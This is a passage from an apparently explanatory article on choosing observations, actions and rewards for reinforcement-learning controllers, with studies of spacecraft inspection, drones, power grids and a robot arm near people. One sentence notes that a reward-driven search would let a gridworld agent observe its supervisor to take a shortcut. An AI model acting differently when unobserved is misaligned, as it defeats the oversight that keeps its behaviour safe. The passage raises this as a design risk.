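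If the policy does better when retrained without an input, the input was probably misleading it. If it does equally well, it didn't need the input. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the learning settings may have suited the old inputs. Jin and colleagues' system predicted that a simulated robot hand would carry objects more reliably without seven calculated inputs, such as distances. Instead, the hand carried the object close to the target in 38% of runs without them and 60% with them. After a change in the learning settings, it completed the whole task in 91% of runs without the inputs and 97% with them, so much of the apparent need for them depended on the settings.

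Another useful check is to change only the learning algorithm and its settings. In a game where the player must fetch a key and leave through a door, this raised success from 20% to 100% with the same observations and reward. Each version also needs enough training. One of Jin and colleagues' designs for this game fell from 80% success to 5% as training continued, while another rose from 8% to nearly 100%.

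### Which version does best on the true outcome?

The choice of score can change whether an observation appears useful. In the STARS programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, researchers tested whether three extra sensors helped a simulated spacecraft inspect 99 points on another one. The sensors gave the number of points already inspected, the angle of the sun, and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sensors were unnecessary for learning the task, but saved fuel and sped up learning.

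The detailed results in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* are more mixed. The researchers trained ten agents with each combination of sensors. Fuel use is again measured in metres per second.

| Extra sensors | Reward | Inspected all points | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 83% | 13.6 |
| Count | 3.26 | 4% | 56.3 |
| Sun | 7.55 | 16% | 8.2 |
| Direction | 8.21 | 58% | 9.5 |
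| Count and sun | 3.22 | 0% | 52.8 |
| Count and direction | 8.70 | 28% | 4.8 |
| Sun and direction | 9.32 | 71% | 3.2 |
| All three | 8.98 | 48% | 5.2 |

The version without extra sensors ranks first for completed inspections but only fifth for reward. Each inspected point added 0.1 to the reward and each metre per second of fuel subtracted 0.1, so missing the last point lowered the reward only as much as using one more metre per second of fuel. The sun and direction sensors are the best choice if one missed point is acceptable, but not if that point could be the damaged one.

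None of these columns measures safety. With the count and sun sensors, runs typically failed, and they usually ended after about 254 of the permitted 1,223 steps. A failed run could end early only if the spacecraft collided or drifted more than 800 metres away. A collision is worse, but the published averages do not show which happened.

Changing the conditions can also reveal faults that the original test misses. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree. Without wind, it succeeded in all 20 runs but came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. In a wind of 9 metres a second, its success rate fell to 55%.

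The designer can run the old policy in the new conditions, as in the drone test, or retrain it there. Retraining is the better test of the spaces. Jaswal and colleagues retrained a policy for a four-legged robot that had to keep its balance when pushed. They doubled the strength of the pushes but kept the same observations and reward, and the success rate fell from 50% to 18%.

### Automating the search

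Trying every combination of inputs by hand soon becomes impractical. Kim and Ha's algorithm adds inputs in groups and then removes those that seem unnecessary:

1. Train a policy on raw sensor readings, such as joint angles, and record its average reward during training.
2. Add a randomly chosen group of related inputs, such as contact sensors or the positions of all body parts.
3. Train a new policy for the same number of steps, and keep the group only if the average reward improves.
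4. If the group stays, train another policy with dropout, which hides each input at random during training, here 10% of the time.
5. Replace one input at a time with random values from its usual range. Remove the input if the score stays about the same or rises. This is the dropout-permutation test.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the results stop improving.

Dropout makes the policy less dependent on any single input, so randomising one disrupts it less. With 10% dropout, randomising the hopping robot's harmful position input raised the score from 1,051 to 1,451, correctly indicating that the input should be removed. With only 1% dropout, randomising it lowered the score from 2,685 to 983. However, more dropout also makes the test policy worse, as the scores before randomisation show.

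Kim and Ha ran the search ten times on each of four simulated tasks. Learning with the inputs it found was generally at least as fast as with the raw sensors or the standard inputs for those tasks. The search didn't find the best inputs for HalfCheetah, a running robot, probably because this robot learns well from few inputs and the algorithm tends to keep redundant ones. For the hopping robot, nine of the ten searches added the speed of the body and none added contact sensors, though engineers consider these important for conventional walking controllers.

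Keramati and Brunskill begin with very few observations and let a person add more. For each current observation, their algorithm looks for signs in the recorded runs that it covers two different situations. It relabels the recordings as if the controller could tell these apart, and estimates the best policy for the enlarged space. It then calculates

score = D · (V_new − V_old),

where V is the estimated value of the best policy and D measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. If the choices are the same, D is zero, so any apparent gain must come from the estimates. The algorithm proposes the split with the highest score, provided it exceeds a threshold, and the person decides whether to add a sensor that can make the distinction.

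In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the algorithm started with two observations. It learned the best policy within 100 attempts after three splits, although the full description had 64 states. In a small maze, it split one observation that covered places needing different moves, and learned faster than an earlier method that used the history of observations. Because the designer was simulated, it is unclear whether a real one could find a suitable sensor.

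*A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* extends the search to 15 design choices, covering the observations, actions, reward, training data and length of each run. The controllers had to run simulated power grids cheaply while keeping voltages and loads within limits. For each of five problems, the researchers tried 100 designs, training each one three times. On every problem, the best designs matched or outperformed one made by hand.

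Voltages and line loads can in principle be worked out from the other readings, but including them as observations helped controllers keep those quantities within their limits. Rescaling actions to what was possible at the time also helped, for example by preventing a controller from requesting full solar power at night. But the designs partly depended on the learning algorithm used in the search. With another algorithm, one design stayed within the limits almost perfectly but had the highest costs of the four combinations tested.

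### What would a search for safety measure?

Most of these methods optimise reward, task success or learning speed. In *Agent^2* (2025), for example, a language model designs the action space with instructions to improve learning efficiency. Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026) chose the observations in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* by comparing training rewards across several candidate sets.

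Such a search can select an unsafe space. In the gridworld with the shortcut, for example, it would let the agent observe its supervisor, because that raises the reward. Keramati and Brunskill's method also would not propose a hand detector if the recorded runs contained no sign of the harm.

A search for safety would have to score harm separately, using measures such as collisions, contact force and the smallest distance to a person. Senczyszyn and colleagues offer a way to choose these measures. They list the harms to prevent, then look for cases where the controller fails to act, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or acts with the wrong strength or duration. The search should test these cases in difficult conditions and measure how much useful work the controller does, because otherwise a controller that never moves would score best. The power grid search comes closest to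 this, since it scored broken limits separately from cost and kept the designs with the best trade-offs.

When harms are rare, the search can select a design that was only lucky. Suppose 100 designs all cause an accident in 2% of runs, and the designers test each design 100 times. Each design has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of having no accidents, so around 13 of these equally dangerous designs will look perfect. The designers need to test the selected design again in new runs before they trust its score.

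### Other remedies

A penalty in the reward is useful when the policy has the information and actions it needs to behave safely but gains nothing from doing so. For example, penalising an agent whenever a safety filter intervenes can make the agent less dependent on the filter. But a penalty does not let the policy distinguish two states that look the same to it.

More varied data can break a misleading link between inputs without removing either of them. In one of the power grid problems, the manual design broke too many limits at all five penalty weights the researchers tried. The best automated designs found valid solutions about 7% more often than a conventional solver. The researchers credit the training data, which mixed recorded grid states with randomly generated ones. These designs also used a high penalty weight, so the penalty seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. Varied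 data helped Zhao and colleagues' robot arms much less than removing the position readings did.

Expert correction suits a cloned policy whose mistakes lead it into situations missing from the recordings. It takes an expert's time, and it can't make up for a missing observation. An expert who sees a hand would tell the arm to stop, but an arm without a hand detector could get the same reading with or without a hand there, so it would be taught both "stop" and "reach" for that reading.

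All three remedies leave the harmful action available. If a single mistake would be unacceptable, the designer also needs to limit the action space.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot arm that picks up cups has a hand detector but still reaches in 135 of 200 trials with a dummy hand beside the cup. Its other inputs are the cup's position and the number of cups on the tray, which holds up to six. Each command lasts half a second, and the arm's top speed is 20 centimetres a second.

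An operator in another room first controls the arm using only these readings and commands. She keeps the arm still in all 200 trials, so the readings and commands are good enough when the hand is already beside the cup.

The designers then take 100 recorded moments when the tray was full and the arm correctly held still. When they change the detector's reading to "no hand", the policy still keeps the arm still in 97 of them. When they restore that reading and change the number of cups from six to three, the arm reaches in 90. The policy is responding mostly to the number of cups. In the simulator, people had reached across the table only to collect a full tray.

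The designers retrain five policies without the cup count and, for comparison, five with it. In 1,000 trials per group, the policies without the count reach towards the hand 4 times, and those with it 660 times. But the policies without the count also keep adding cups to a full tray, so the designers restore the count and make the simulated people reach at random times. Five policies trained this way reach towards the hand 5 times in 1,000 trials and stop when the tray is full. A larger penalty for hitting hands would have achieved little in the old simulator, because a policy that followed the count almost never hit one there.

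Finally, the designers test these policies with a dummy hand that moves in suddenly, and record contacts as well as delivered cups. The arm touches the hand in 80 of 1,000 trials, whether or not the policy has the count. The designers then repeat the first test with the moving hand. The operator touches it about as often, even with live video, and so does a planner that receives the simulator's full state but no advance information about the hand's movement.

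This suggests that the action space is at fault. Once the arm starts a move, it can travel 10 centimetres before the next command. Sending ten commands a second would reduce this to 2 centimetres. The designers make that change and retrain the policy, because it has only learned to choose half-second moves. They then repeat the trials with both the still and the moving hand.
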